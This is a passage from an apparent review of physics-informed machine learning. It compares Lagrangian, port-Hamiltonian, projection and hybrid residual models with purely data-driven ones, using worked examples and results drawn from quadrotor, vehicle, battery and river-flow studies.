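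Piccinini and colleagues compare two designs. A Lagrangian neural network learns the Lagrangian ℒ as one unrestricted function, which suits a wide range of systems, including charged particles. A deep Lagrangian network, aimed at robots, learns the potential energy and the inertia matrix M(q) separately. M plays the role of mass for a machine with several joints, and the kinetic energy is ½vᵀMv, where v is the vector of joint velocities. The network outputs a triangular matrix T with positive numbers on its diagonal and computes M = TTᵀ. This makes the kinetic energy of any movement positive, so no joint in the model can have negative mass and accelerate in the opposite direction to the force applied to it.

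The Lagrangian equation then determines how the forces depend on speed, which should help at speeds missing from the training data. However, the robot design is less general because it assumes a kinetic energy of the form ½vᵀMv. Piccinini and colleagues note that most tests of either design still use machines with few joints.

### Letting friction and control back in

Almost every machine has friction and somebody operating it. Port-Hamiltonian networks make room for both, and *Dissipative SymODEN* (2020) was an early example. *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) writes the general form as

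dx/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gu

Here x is the state, ∇H the list of slopes of H, and u the control input, such as a motor's torque. The matrix J passes energy between its forms, R drains it, and G describes how the input acts on the system. The network may learn all of these, but its structure forces J to be antisymmetric (equal to minus its own transpose) and R to be positive semi-definite, which means that zᵀRz is never negative for any z. The energy then changes at the rate

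dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu

J drops out because it is antisymmetric, and the first term can't be positive. For the oscillator with a push u, the form gives dp/dt = −q − 0.1p + u and dH/dt = −0.1p² + pu. Without a push, energy falls at the rate 0.1p², as it should.

The network can still learn the wrong amount of friction, but never negative friction. *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* concludes from this that any strict minimum of the learned energy is a stable resting state if nothing drives the system.

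The guarantee weakens as the model gains more freedom to fit the data. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Learning Explicit Time-Dependent Dynamical Systems* (2021) presents a network that also learns the driving force from data when that force was not recorded. The learned force can add whatever energy is needed to match the observations. *Port-metriplectic neural networks* (2022) warns that port-Hamiltonian forms do not by themselves guarantee the laws of thermodynamics. In the oscillator, for instance, energy lost to friction disappears from H, but a model that predicts when a real brake will overheat has to account for that energy as heat.

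### Layers that know how a car moves

A network that outputs a car's future positions directly can predict that the car will hop sideways into the next lane. Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, combined the network with a physical model of vehicle motion to rule out such paths. In designs of this kind, the network predicts the acceleration a and the steering angle δ, and a fixed layer works out where they take the car. A common choice for that layer is the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one:

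dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = (v/ℓ) tan δ,  dv/dt = a

Here x and y give the position, θ is the heading, v is the speed and ℓ is the distance between the axles. A squashing function such as δ = δₘₐₓ tanh(s) keeps the controls within bounds, where s is the network's raw output and tanh always lies between −1 and 1. Because the layer is differentiable, training can trace an error in position back to the acceleration and steering that caused it.

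With ℓ = 2.8 metres and a steering limit of 30 degrees, no predicted path can curve more tightly than a circle of radius 4.8 metres. That is sensible in a car park, but at 30 metres per second the same circle would need a sideways acceleration of about 19 g, and ordinary tyres can provide only about 1 g. The layer's hard constraint covers only geometry, so it allows this prediction unless the engineer adds a separate constraint for tyre grip by making the steering limit shrink with speed.

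These layers add little computation, but they require knowledge of the vehicle. *TPK* (2025) describes a two-axle model as more accurate than the bicycle model, but it requires many parameters for each vehicle, which a self-driving car can only estimate for the vehicles around it. There is no standard model for pedestrians, and some predictors use none for them. The alternative, checking each path afterwards and replacing it with a rule-based one if it fails, reduces accuracy.

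### Cells that only move water around

The mass-conserving LSTM needs much less knowledge. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a series one step at a time and carries a set of memory cells forward. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the cells into stores of some conserved quantity, such as water in a river basin. Each step has three parts:

m = Rc + ix
c_new = (1 − o)m
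h = om

The list c holds the amount of water in each cell, and x is the new rain. The shares i divide the rain among the cells, and R moves water between cells. Each cell then releases a fraction o of its contents, which makes up the outflow h. A softmax function produces i and every column of R by turning lists of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, so the network can learn only how to divide the water.

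Suppose two cells hold 10 and 5 units of water. R moves a fifth of each cell's contents to the other, which leaves 9 and 6. Five units of rain then arrive, and i sends 3 to the first cell and 2 to the second, making 12 and 8. If the first cell releases 25 per cent of its water and the second releases 10 per cent, 3.8 units flow out and 16.2 remain. The total is conserved, since the 15 units stored at the start plus the 5 units of rain equal the 3.8 released plus the 16.2 remaining. This would hold for any other shares. Temperature, sunlight and similar readings can change the shares but cannot add water.

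The model of Hoedt and colleagues does not need an equation for how water moves through soil. They contrast this with PINNs, which need the full governing equations. Under the earlier classification of priors, their model enforces the exact law and learns the closures.

A cell may hold its water indefinitely, which Hoedt and colleagues present as useful when some of the input should never reach the output. The network can store evaporated water this way, for example. But it can also retain water that should have reached the river and still satisfy the conservation law. It can't create water, so if a gauge misses part of a storm, the network can't make up for the missing rain.

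The design also works for energy. On simulated pendulums with friction, its mean squared error averaged 0.01, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary LSTM. It needs more computation than an ordinary LSTM, because in its most general form the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of cells rather than the square. The constraint can also reduce accuracy. On river flow, the model scored slightly below an ordinary LSTM overall.

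### Projecting onto a conserved quantity

Cardoso-Bihlo and Bihlo fixed the starting state exactly because, in a system without friction, it sets the energy for the whole motion. The last layer of their PINN moves every predicted state to the nearest one with the right energy, or the right value of whatever else the system conserves. Unlike a Hamiltonian network, this layer needs a formula for the conserved quantity, but it works for any ordinary differential equation that has such a quantity.

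The states of the frictionless oscillator with energy 0.5 form a circle, so the linear formula no longer gives a point exactly on it. Newton's method applies the formula repeatedly, treating the circle as a straight line near the current point. For a prediction of (0.9, 0.6), which has energy 0.585, the first step brings the energy to 0.503 and the second to 0.500005.

Early in training, the predictions may be so far off that the nearest state that obeys the physical laws is the wrong one. Cardoso-Bihlo and Bihlo therefore began without projection and added Newton steps as training went on. Over 30 time units, an ordinary PINN for the frictionless oscillator lost energy as if it had friction, while the projected one kept its energy constant to rounding error. They also tested a spinning body, three interacting vortices, a simplified weather model and a double pendulum. The double pendulum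 is chaotic, and the projected network, the unprojected one and a standard solver all ended up with different motions, so getting the energy right was not enough to determine which motion was correct.

The method can fail when the states that obey the conservation laws form several separate pieces, because the nearest piece may be the wrong one. It also doesn't extend to partial differential equations, because they conserve totals over a whole region, and adjusting each point separately can't control those totals. Cardoso-Bihlo and Bihlo acknowledge that conventional solvers can conserve the same quantities in all five of their examples.

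### The 2025 test of hard constraints

The model by Spotorno and colleagues fixes the known part of the equation inside a numerical solver and uses a network to supply the missing part. During a rollout, it projects each new state onto the known conserved quantities before taking the next step.

Their first test, on lithium-ion batteries, needed no projection because the solver could satisfy the extra equations directly. The task was to predict a battery's voltage as it discharged, given the current and the temperature, and the network replaced one complicated term in the battery equations. Its mean error was 0.038 volts, compared with 0.113 for a PINN of the same size and 0.146 for a neural ODE. Even a version of their model with only 68 weights had an error of 0.100. The comparison favours their model, though, because Spotorno and colleagues deliberately gave every model raw, unscaled numbers,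 which ordinary networks handle badly. They acknowledge this handicap. Their model was also slow, taking 3.5 seconds per prediction compared with 0.01 for the PINN.

The second test covered six simulated systems and included a projected neural ODE, which learns the whole equation from data. These are the average violations of the conserved quantity or constraint:

| System | Projected model with known physics | Projected neural ODE | PINN |
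|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.10 |
| Predator and prey | 2.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 |
| Two bodies | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 |
| Nonlinear spring | 0.6 | undefined | 1.2 |
| Robot arm | 2.0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 |
| Rigid body | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 |

According to the paper's text, both projected models have violations of around 10⁻⁷, but its results show this only for the neural ODE. The team's model only halves the PINN's violations. On the rigid body it scored 0.500, no better than the 0.495 of a version with no constraint. The team supplied no known physics for that system, so the two projected models should have been nearly the same. The most likely explanation for the difference is a fault in the code or in how the team measured violations. The neural ODE's results still show that projection can enforce a law almost exactly.

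On the rigid body, adding a soft penalty to the unconstrained model raised its mean error from 0.024 to 0.090 and barely reduced the violations. That counts against this penalty on this system. Spotorno and colleagues call the result definitive evidence that projection is necessary, but their projected model violated the physical law just as badly, so its lower error of 0.019 can't have come from obeying it.

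Projection also had practical drawbacks. Spotorno and colleagues tried a fast version, which reuses one approximation at each step, and a thorough one, which solves the projection problem fully. For the mass on a spring, training a neural ODE with the thorough version took more than 2.7 hours, while training a PINN took five seconds. On the predator-prey system, both models that used the thorough version failed to return usable numbers. The researchers also warn that projecting onto a wrong law may do more damage than stepping through a slightly wrong equation.

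They expected the known physics to help most when data were scarce. Of the six systems, the robot arm was the only one where their model clearly beat the PINN with little data, needing just a tenth of it. But the known physics there was the entire equation, so the network had nothing left to learn. The PINN did better on the mass on a spring, where the only known physics was that velocity is the rate of change of position.

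## The case for keeping the engineer's model and learning only a correction

The battery model that Spotorno and colleagues tested was a hybrid, with a network in place of one complicated term. The argument for this design is that engineers already have mostly correct equations for cars, aircraft and chemical plants. A network that learns only the error of an existing model has much less to learn than one that must learn the same physics, including gravity, from recorded data.

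Hybrid models should also do better where data are sparse, because the engineer's model still works there. This assumes that the learned correction stays small far from its training data, which an ordinary network does not ensure.

Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020) argue in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning* that a hybrid model can also use the fast, stable solvers that mathematicians have developed over the last century, because it is still a differential equation. A PINN does without these solvers because it turns the solution of an equation into one large optimisation.

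### Where the network goes

The simplest hybrid adds the correction to the known rate of change:

dx/dt = f_known(x) + g_learned(x)

Suppose an engineer's model of the mass on a spring leaves out friction. The model is dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x, where v is the velocity, and the network should learn to add −0.1v to the second equation. Training works as it does for a neural ODE.

A network can instead set the coefficients of the known model as conditions change:

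x'' + c(s)x' + x = 0

Here the network computes the friction c from sensor readings s, such as the temperature of the damper. If its last layer outputs only positive numbers, friction can never add energy. But the form of the equation is fixed, so it can't describe a spring that stiffens as it stretches. This version dates from the 1990s, and a 1992 paper by Psichogios and Ungar was one of the first examples.

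The network can also stand in for a single unknown term. Rackauckas and colleagues call any differential equation that contains a flexible learned function a universal differential equation. A neural ODE is the extreme case, in which the network is the whole equation. Their introductory example has x prey and y predators:

dx/dt = αx + U₁(x, y)
dy/dt = −θy + U₂(x, y)

The scientist knows the prey's birth rate α and assumes that predators die off at a steady rate θ, which is estimated during training. The networks U₁ and U₂ learn what happens when the two species meet. Rackauckas and colleagues then searched for short formulas that matched the trained networks, and recovered the correct terms, both proportional to xy. The same search failed on rates of change estimated directly from the same data.

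Training the correction can be harder than training a plain neural ODE because engineering models are often stiff, meaning they mix very fast and very slow changes. The backward-in-time method that Chen and colleagues used to save memory can become unstable on stiff models. Rackauckas and colleagues compared a popular neural ODE library with their own software and found that the library failed in this way on six of eight test systems. Their remedy is to store some intermediate states, which takes more memory.

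Many papers use "physics-infused" for hybrid models, but with different meanings. In *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments* (2026), the term describes a rotor model fitted to flight data, plus a network that corrects its forces. In *Efficient Training of Transfer Mapping in Physics-Infused Machine Learning Models* (2022), which is about drone noise, and *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Towards A Real-Time Spacecraft Thermal Simulator* (2024), the network adjusts the inputs to a simplified physical model until that model's output matches a detailed model's. A design that only adjusts inputs can't predict anything the simplified model couldn't produce by itself. Piccinini and colleagues use "physics-encoded" for hand-written models combined with learned parts, and also for hard constraints.

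### One motion, many splits

With an added correction, you can't tell from any amount of data which part of the model is the physics, a problem that a plain network doesn't have. For example, −x + g(x) equals −2x + (g(x) + x), so a model with the coefficient 1 and one with the coefficient 2 can make identical predictions for every x.

This doesn't matter for forecasts in familiar conditions, but it does when somebody reads the coefficient as a fact about the system, as a doctor might read the strength of insulin, or when the model is used outside the range of its training data. For example, one model of the spring could have stiffness 1 and the correction −0.1v, and another could have stiffness 2 and the correction x − 0.1v. They agree exactly until they reach states where the correction has no data. If the correction fades to zero there, the first becomes a frictionless spring of the right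 stiffness, while the second oscillates 41 per cent too fast. In the extreme case, a network can learn a correction that cancels the physical model altogether.

Training fits the coefficients and the network together, so an error in one can hide an error in the other. *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations* (Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues, 2024) argues that engineers therefore need to estimate the uncertainty in both.

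### Making the correction as small as possible

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, proposed a way to choose among the splits. Their method, APHYNITY, looks for the smallest correction that still fits the data:

minimise ‖g‖, subject to f_known + g reproducing the recorded trajectories

They measure ‖g‖ by squaring the correction at every recorded state and adding the squares. Since no network fits its recordings exactly, the actual loss is ‖g‖ plus λ times the trajectory error. The multiplier λ keeps growing as long as an error remains, so fitting the data takes priority.

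The family of equations that the engineer allows determines whether there is a single smallest correction. The smallest correction is the difference between the true dynamics and the nearest member of that family. Yin and colleagues prove that the split between model and correction is unique if the family is a Chebyshev set, meaning that there is always exactly one nearest member. With distances based on sums of squares, every closed convex family has this property. A family is convex if a blend of any two members is also a member. The springs x'' = −ax qualify, since averaging a = 1 and a = 3 gives a = 2. The family x'' = −sin(ax) is not convex, so two values of a might give equally near members. The proof covers only the states that the recordings visit, and nothing determines the correction elsewhere.

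Even a unique split between the known part and the correction can be wrong. If the known part of the spring model omits friction and assumes a stiffness a, the correction must be (a − 1)x − 0.1v. The sum of its squares over the whole motion, from release to rest, is smallest at a = 0.990, although the true stiffness is 1. This happens because the friction force points outwards slightly more than inwards as the swing dies down, so it slightly resembles the effect of a weaker spring.

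The error grows with friction. For the heavily damped case θ'' + 2θ' + 2θ = 0, Yin and colleagues state that minimizing the correction gives the true stiffness of 2. This is right if position and velocity are uncorrelated across the recorded states. But along the trajectory in their example, θ = e⁻ᵗ cos t, the correction is smallest at a stiffness of −0.67, which would mean a spring that pushes away from equilibrium.

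Their main tests used simulated data. For a pendulum with friction, they trained on 25 short trajectories and compared several models:

| Model | Log of mean squared error (lower is better) | Error in coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | −2.84 | none to estimate |
| Frictionless equation alone | −0.14 | 13.2% |
| Frictionless equation + ordinary correction | −7.02 | 4.5% |
| Frictionless equation + APHYNITY | −7.86 | 4.0% |
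| Full equation alone | −8.28 | 0.45% |
| Full equation + ordinary correction | −7.60 | 4.65% |
| Full equation + APHYNITY | −8.31 | 0.39% |

The frictionless equation alone got its only coefficient wrong because the fitted value compensated for the missing friction. Adding any correction removed most of this error, and penalising the correction's size helped only slightly more. The penalty helped much more when the equation was already complete, because an unpenalised correction then took over part of the physics unnecessarily. It also helped on a simulated chemical system with its reaction terms missing, where APHYNITY, which uses the penalty, had a coefficient error of 2.3 per cent. For the unpenalised correction, the paper gives both 6.4 and 8.4 per cent.

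An engineer can take a large learned correction as a sign that the equation is missing something. For the pendulum, the correction's squared size was 132 with the frictionless equation and 8.5 with the full one.

Researchers still use APHYNITY as a baseline, for example in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026). The same paper tests an alternative by Claes and colleagues, which first trains an ordinary model and then fits the physics to that model's average response to the inputs the physics covers.

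### Quadrotors at 65 kilometres per hour

The best-measured case comes from small four-rotor aircraft. Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroBEM*, recorded 96 flights of a 752-gram racing quadrotor in a large motion-capture hall, an hour and a quarter in all, at up to 65 kilometres per hour. Their model adds a correction to the forces and the torques:

m dv/dt = Q(f_prop + f_res) + mg
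J dω/dt = τ_prop + τ_res − ω × Jω

Here v is the velocity, ω the rate of rotation, m the mass, J the resistance to rotation, and g gravity. Q converts forces from the aircraft's axes to the ground's. The terms marked "prop" come from a hand-written model of the propellers, and those marked "res" come from the network.

The simplest propeller model makes thrust proportional to the square of the motor speed, which works well only near hover. Bauersfeld and colleagues used blade-element-momentum theory, which adds up the lift and drag along each blade and balances the total against the momentum of the air pushed down. The theory treats each rotor separately, so it leaves out how the rotors disturb the air around each other and the body. No sensor measures that airflow, but it can be partly inferred from recent motion, so their neural network receives the velocities and motor speeds of the past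 50 milliseconds.

These are the typical (root-mean-square) force errors, in newtons, on test flights that covered the full range of speeds:

| Model | Trained at all speeds | Trained only up to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Blade theory alone | 0.982 | not reported |
| Network alone | 0.438 | 1.194 |
| Simple thrust law + network | 0.458 | 0.817 |
| Blade theory + network | 0.335 | 0.549 |

With full data, the hybrid's error was 66 per cent lower than that of blade theory and 24 per cent lower than that of the network alone. The column for slow training flights better supports the argument about thin data, because without fast flights to learn from, the network alone did worse than blade theory alone, while the hybrid kept most of its accuracy. The quality of the physics also mattered, since adding the simple thrust law to the network gave no improvement with full data.

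The torque results are less favourable to the hybrid. Blade theory alone had a torque error of 0.074 newton-metres, compared with 0.029 for a model that always predicts zero, so the hybrid's correction first had to undo a bad prediction. With training up to 5 metres per second, the network alone had a torque error of 0.006 and the hybrid 0.021.

Bauersfeld and colleagues also flew each model through test courses in simulation and compared the paths with real flights. On the fastest figure-of-eight, the hybrid was off by 0.29 metres, blade theory by 0.55 and the network alone by 0.78. On slow courses, the hybrid had little or no advantage over a polynomial model that needs much less computation. On one course, the simulated quadrotor crashed when the network alone supplied its forces and torques. The researchers say that a purely learned term sometimes set up a feedback loop in the predicted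 torques that ended in a crash.

### When the hand-written part is weak

In *NanoBench*, Ullah and Baca (2026) tested a poorer physical model on a much smaller quadrotor, which weighed 41 grams with its tracking markers. Their equations left out torque, so the predicted rotation rate stayed at its initial value. Over 10 milliseconds, the physical model alone was accurate to 0.3 millimetres. After half a second its error was 636 millimetres, more than twice the error from predicting that the quadrotor would stay where it was.

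Adding a correction gave the lowest total error over the half-second, but not the lowest at every moment. At a tenth of a second, the hybrid was off by 12 millimetres and the network alone by 45. By half a second, the network was more accurate, with an error of 228 millimetres compared with 262 for the hybrid. The correction also raised the error at the first step from 0.3 to 3.6 millimetres. The design may partly explain these results. Ullah and Baca ran the physical model alone and then corrected its output, whereas Bauersfeld and colleagues corrected the forces inside the equation, before errors could build up.

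A more recent project from Bauersfeld's group in Zurich also started from simple physics but kept collecting data. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the basic equations of a rigid body, without blade theory, and learned corrections to the acceleration and the rate of rotation. A workstation retrained the corrections and the controller during flight, taking about nine seconds each time. In about 100 seconds of flying, the quadrotor's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. After the team clipped the propellers or added a 60-gram load, a single update removed most of the extra tracking error.

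The correction accounts for only part of the speed, because a separate part of the system raised the pace whenever tracking was good enough. A simulated test in wind gives a fairer comparison, since both versions had that part. After one update, the corrected version's tracking error was about a quarter of the uncorrected version's, and its top speed eventually reached 6.8 metres per second, compared with 4.7. To stop the controller from exploiting errors in the model, Ren and colleagues kept rollouts short and started each from the latest measured state. They acknowledge that the correction learns only from the states the quadrotor visits, so it remains least reliable at the edge of what the aircraft can do.

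### Keeping the learned motion stable

A correction can fit its data well and still make a long rollout diverge. If the known part is the frictionless spring and the network learns a correction g to dv/dt, the energy changes at the rate v·g. The model gains energy wherever v is positive and the network learns even a slightly positive g. One fix is to write the correction as g = −d(x, v)·v, where d is a network whose output can't be negative. The rate becomes −d·v², so the energy can never rise.

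The energy here serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is lowest at rest and never increases along any predicted path. In *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) describe this and several other ways to enforce stability. The function must be chosen carefully. For populations of predators and prey, they suggest the sum of the squared populations. That constraint would prevent a model from predicting an impossible population explosion, but also from predicting that both species increase at once, which happens in every ordinary predator-prey cycle.

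For a linear model, xₙ₊₁ = Kxₙ, stability depends on the eigenvalues of K, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain patterns at each step. If they all have magnitude below 1, every disturbance dies out. Drgoňa and colleagues apply this to nonlinear systems by training one network to translate measurements into coordinates where the motion is nearly linear, and another to translate back. They guarantee that K is stable by building it from two matrices that preserve length and one that only shrinks. If training only penalises the first two for failing to preserve length, the constraint is soft and stability is no longer guaranteed. Even when the constraint is enforced exactly, the method suits only systems that settle down by themselves, which excludes a frictionless spring because it swings for ever and has eigenvalues of magnitude exactly 1.

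Port-Hamiltonian networks can't create energy, but Drgoňa and colleagues point out that this doesn't ensure that the resting point is in the right place. If engineers know where the system comes to rest, they can add a term to the loss that makes the learned energy flat there. A network whose energy surface is always bowl-shaped can stabilise the point, but it can't represent systems with several resting points.

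Quadrotor engineers often limit how sharply the correction can vary. According to *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026), the earlier systems Neural Lander and Neural Swarm enforced a smooth correction so that their controllers could be proved stable, while another well-known line of work leaves its correction unconstrained. Ren and colleagues penalise the spectral norm of each layer, which is the most that the layer's weights can stretch an input. The penalty lowers the sensitivity L that makes rollout errors grow, but it doesn't set a firm limit. A correction can also be too smooth, since the air around a quadrotor changes abruptly near the ground or in another aircraft's wake.

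## The case for learning mainly from data

Physics losses, hard constraints and hybrid models all commit the engineer to some physics before training starts. People who prefer to learn mainly from data see little benefit in this. They argue that a conventional solver can already use equations that are complete and accurate, and that imposing incomplete or inaccurate ones may stop the model from using information in the data.

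People who favor learning mainly from data argue that even a true law, such as conservation of mass or energy, can make a bad constraint when instruments miss part of what the law covers. The best evidence comes from river-flow forecasting, where researchers have trained the same type of network on data from hundreds of rivers, with and without enforcing conservation of mass.

### When the equations are known

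The usual alternative to a PINN is the finite element method, which divides a region into small cells and fits a simple function to the solution in each one. *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* (Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues, 2023) compares the computing time and accuracy of the two methods on Poisson's equation in one, two and three dimensions, the Allen-Cahn equation in one dimension, and a version of Schrödinger's equation in one and two dimensions. The PINNs did not outperform the finite element method.

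These problems had known equations in at most three dimensions, so the result isn't evidence against using PINNs to estimate unknown coefficients or unmeasured pressures. Training has also improved since 2023, as the work on fluid singularities showed, but that was a specialised use. For an ordinary problem with a known equation, a conventional solver is still the sensible first choice.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles reporting that a learned solver beat a conventional one on equations of fluid flow. They judged that 60 of the articles (79 per cent) had compared the learned solver with a weak baseline.

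Researchers can easily overstate a learned solver's speed advantage by accident if they compare it with a more accurate conventional solver. Suppose that halving a conventional solver's grid spacing cuts its error to a quarter and takes four times as long. On a very fine grid, it takes ten times as long as a learned solver, but its error is 64 times smaller than the learned solver's 1 per cent. Doubling the grid spacing three times would raise the conventional solver's error to the same 1 per cent and cut its running time to a sixty-fourth, making it about six times faster than the learned solver.

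McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread signs of outcome reporting bias, in which researchers leave out a study's less flattering results, and of publication bias, in which unsuccessful studies go unpublished. Their criticism covers machine learning for these equations in general, so it supports conventional solvers rather than learning from data. It is also a reason to be cautious about small reported improvements from any of the methods in the earlier sections.

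### Floods larger than any in the river's training years

Nobody has a complete equation for how rain becomes river flow. Soil, rock, snow and plants all affect it, and most of the water's route is underground. Hydrologists have long worried that a network trained on past flows would fail in an extreme flood, when people most need the forecast.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested this on 498 river basins in the United States. They compared an ordinary LSTM with the mass-conserving LSTM of Hoedt and colleagues, which can only store, move and release the rain it receives. They also ran two models with hand-written equations. The conceptual Sacramento model treats a basin as a few stores of water with simple rules for the flow between them, and the US National Water Model describes the processes in more detail.

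For the hardest test, the team trained the networks, and fitted the Sacramento model, only on years in which a river's highest flow stayed at or below its five-year flood, the level it has a 20 per cent chance of exceeding in any year. They then tested on years with larger floods. Their main score was the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(q̂ₜ − qₜ)² / Σ(qₜ − q̄)²

where qₜ is the measured flow on day t, q̂ₜ the predicted flow and q̄ the average measured flow. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. These are the medians across the basins:

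| Model | NSE, ordinary test (1996–2014) | NSE, years with larger floods | Bias in the highest 2% of flows, years with larger floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% |

The scores are higher in flood years partly because the NSE measures squared error relative to how much the flow varies. If the flow on three days is 1, 2 and 9 units and the forecast is 2, 2 and 7, the squared errors add up to 5 and the NSE is 0.87. If the flow is 3, 4 and 5, the same total squared error gives an NSE of −1.5 because the flow hardly varies. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a column than between columns.

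Both networks beat both hand-written models on NSE, including in the flood years, so the old worry was wrong for these rivers. The National Water Model did slightly better than the LSTM on the peaks of floods expected once in 25 to 100 years. However, its developers had calibrated it on all the years from 2009 to 2013, so it may have benefited from data on some large floods. All four models underestimated the highest flows, which is more dangerous for a flood warning than overestimating them.

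The mass constraint made no real difference in the ordinary test and lowered the score in the flood years. This surprised Frame and colleagues, who had expected it to help with record rainfall because an ordinary LSTM can lose surplus water, while the constrained one must account for it. Hoedt and colleagues had also reported that the constraint reduced bias in high flows. Frame's team found that it did so slightly in the 1990s, from −18 to −17 per cent, but in 1996–2014 the bias was −13 per cent with the constraint and −7 per cent without it. This measure therefore varies too much between periods to show whether the constraint helps.

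They argue that a large network can already represent the functions that obey the law. A constraint can only remove functions, so it improves accuracy only if it helps training find a better one among those that remain. The argument is sound about accuracy, but it leaves open how often a constraint helps training. A hard constraint also guarantees that predictions obey the law, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

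### Rain and river records that don't balance

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 why requiring a model to conserve water might make its predictions worse. Rain gauges miss some rain, and water can enter or leave a basin underground. Suppose 100 millimetres of water falls on a mountain basin, the gauges record 80, and 90 reaches the river. A model that can release only the recorded rain can't keep predicting 90 year after year, although 90 is correct. An ordinary network can learn from the records that this river delivers more water than the gauges measure. Beven proposed that this freedom might explain why networks outperform hand-written models, which must also conserve water.

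Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested the idea with two sets of rainfall data, called Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree. At least one had to be wrong, and the results suggested that Daymet overstates rainfall in the eastern United States. If balancing the books were the main handicap, the mass-conserving LSTM should have done about as badly as the Sacramento model. These are the median NSE scores across 530 basins:

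| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The conservation constraint accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model with Daymet data, and for none of the gap with NLDAS data. Frame and colleagues conclude that imposing conservation generally harms predictions but explains only a small part of the gap.

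Both halves of that conclusion need some qualification. On a second overall score, the ordinary LSTM did better in 323 basins and the constrained one in 208 with Daymet rainfall data, but with NLDAS data the ordinary one did better in 249 and the constrained one in 282. The harm from the constraint therefore depended on the rainfall data. Another measure was mutual information, which is how much a prediction reduces uncertainty about the real flow. With all the basins combined, the LSTM scored 0.40 on Daymet, the constrained version 0.37 and the Sacramento model 0.33. By that measure, the constraint accounts for a not insignificant share, about two-fifths, of the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model.

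The test was probably also an easy one for the constraint. The mass-conserving LSTM can store the excess when Daymet overestimates rainfall, but it can't replace missing rain, as the mountain example would require.

Both networks scored higher with Daymet than with NLDAS, although Daymet was probably the more biased of the two. The Sacramento model scored lower, even though the team had calibrated it separately for every basin. The networks had evidently learned how the rainfall error varied from place to place and used the remaining information. The constrained network could do this too, so most of the Sacramento model's trouble must come from its closures, the rules for how water moves between its stores. In this experiment, enforcing the exact law reduced accuracy only a little, and the closures probably reduced it a good deal more.

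Even Frame and colleagues would keep strict conservation in models of the whole Earth. In a long climate simulation, small unexplained losses in each river basin could eventually remove all the water from the global cycle.

### One river at a time

In a Chinese study, *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, Li and Zhao (2024) found that the same constraint helps. They used 531 of the same American basins, but trained a separate network for each. They gave the networks between 1 and 15 years of data and repeated every run with ten different random starting weights, for a total of 95,580 tests across three types of model. The third model, EXP-HYDRO, is a simple conceptual model with one store for snow and another for the rest of the basin's water.

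They scored the forecasts with the Kling-Gupta efficiency,

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²)

where r is the correlation between predicted and measured flow, β is the ratio of their averages and γ the ratio of their standard deviations. A perfect forecast again scores 1. These are the medians:

| Years of training data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | EXP-HYDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
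| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

With one year of data, the ordinary LSTM was almost useless and the model with the most built-in physics did best. With 15 years, the constraint made no difference and both networks outperformed EXP-HYDRO. The constrained network also varied less between random starts, with a typical spread in KGE of 0.036 on three years of data, compared with 0.073 for the ordinary network.

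Li and Zhao also trained the models on six of each river's driest years, then tested them on other dry years and on some of the wettest. The LSTM's median score fell from 0.60 on the dry years to 0.45 on the wet ones, and the constrained version's fell from 0.61 to 0.52. EXP-HYDRO's barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.59. When they trained the models on wet years and tested them on dry ones, EXP-HYDRO's score fell the most, so extra physics didn't always make a model transfer better.

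A referee of the study's January version pointed out that LSTMs need many basins to work well, so the constraint may have looked good only because it was compared with a poorly trained network. Li and Zhao revised the paper as *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction* (2024), repeated the tests on 50 basins with different training settings, and got similar results. One referee called the revision interesting and important. Another found too little new in it and objected that a model can be consistent and still be wrong. The preprint site now marks the revised version as withdrawn and gives no reason.

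### Why the river results can all be right

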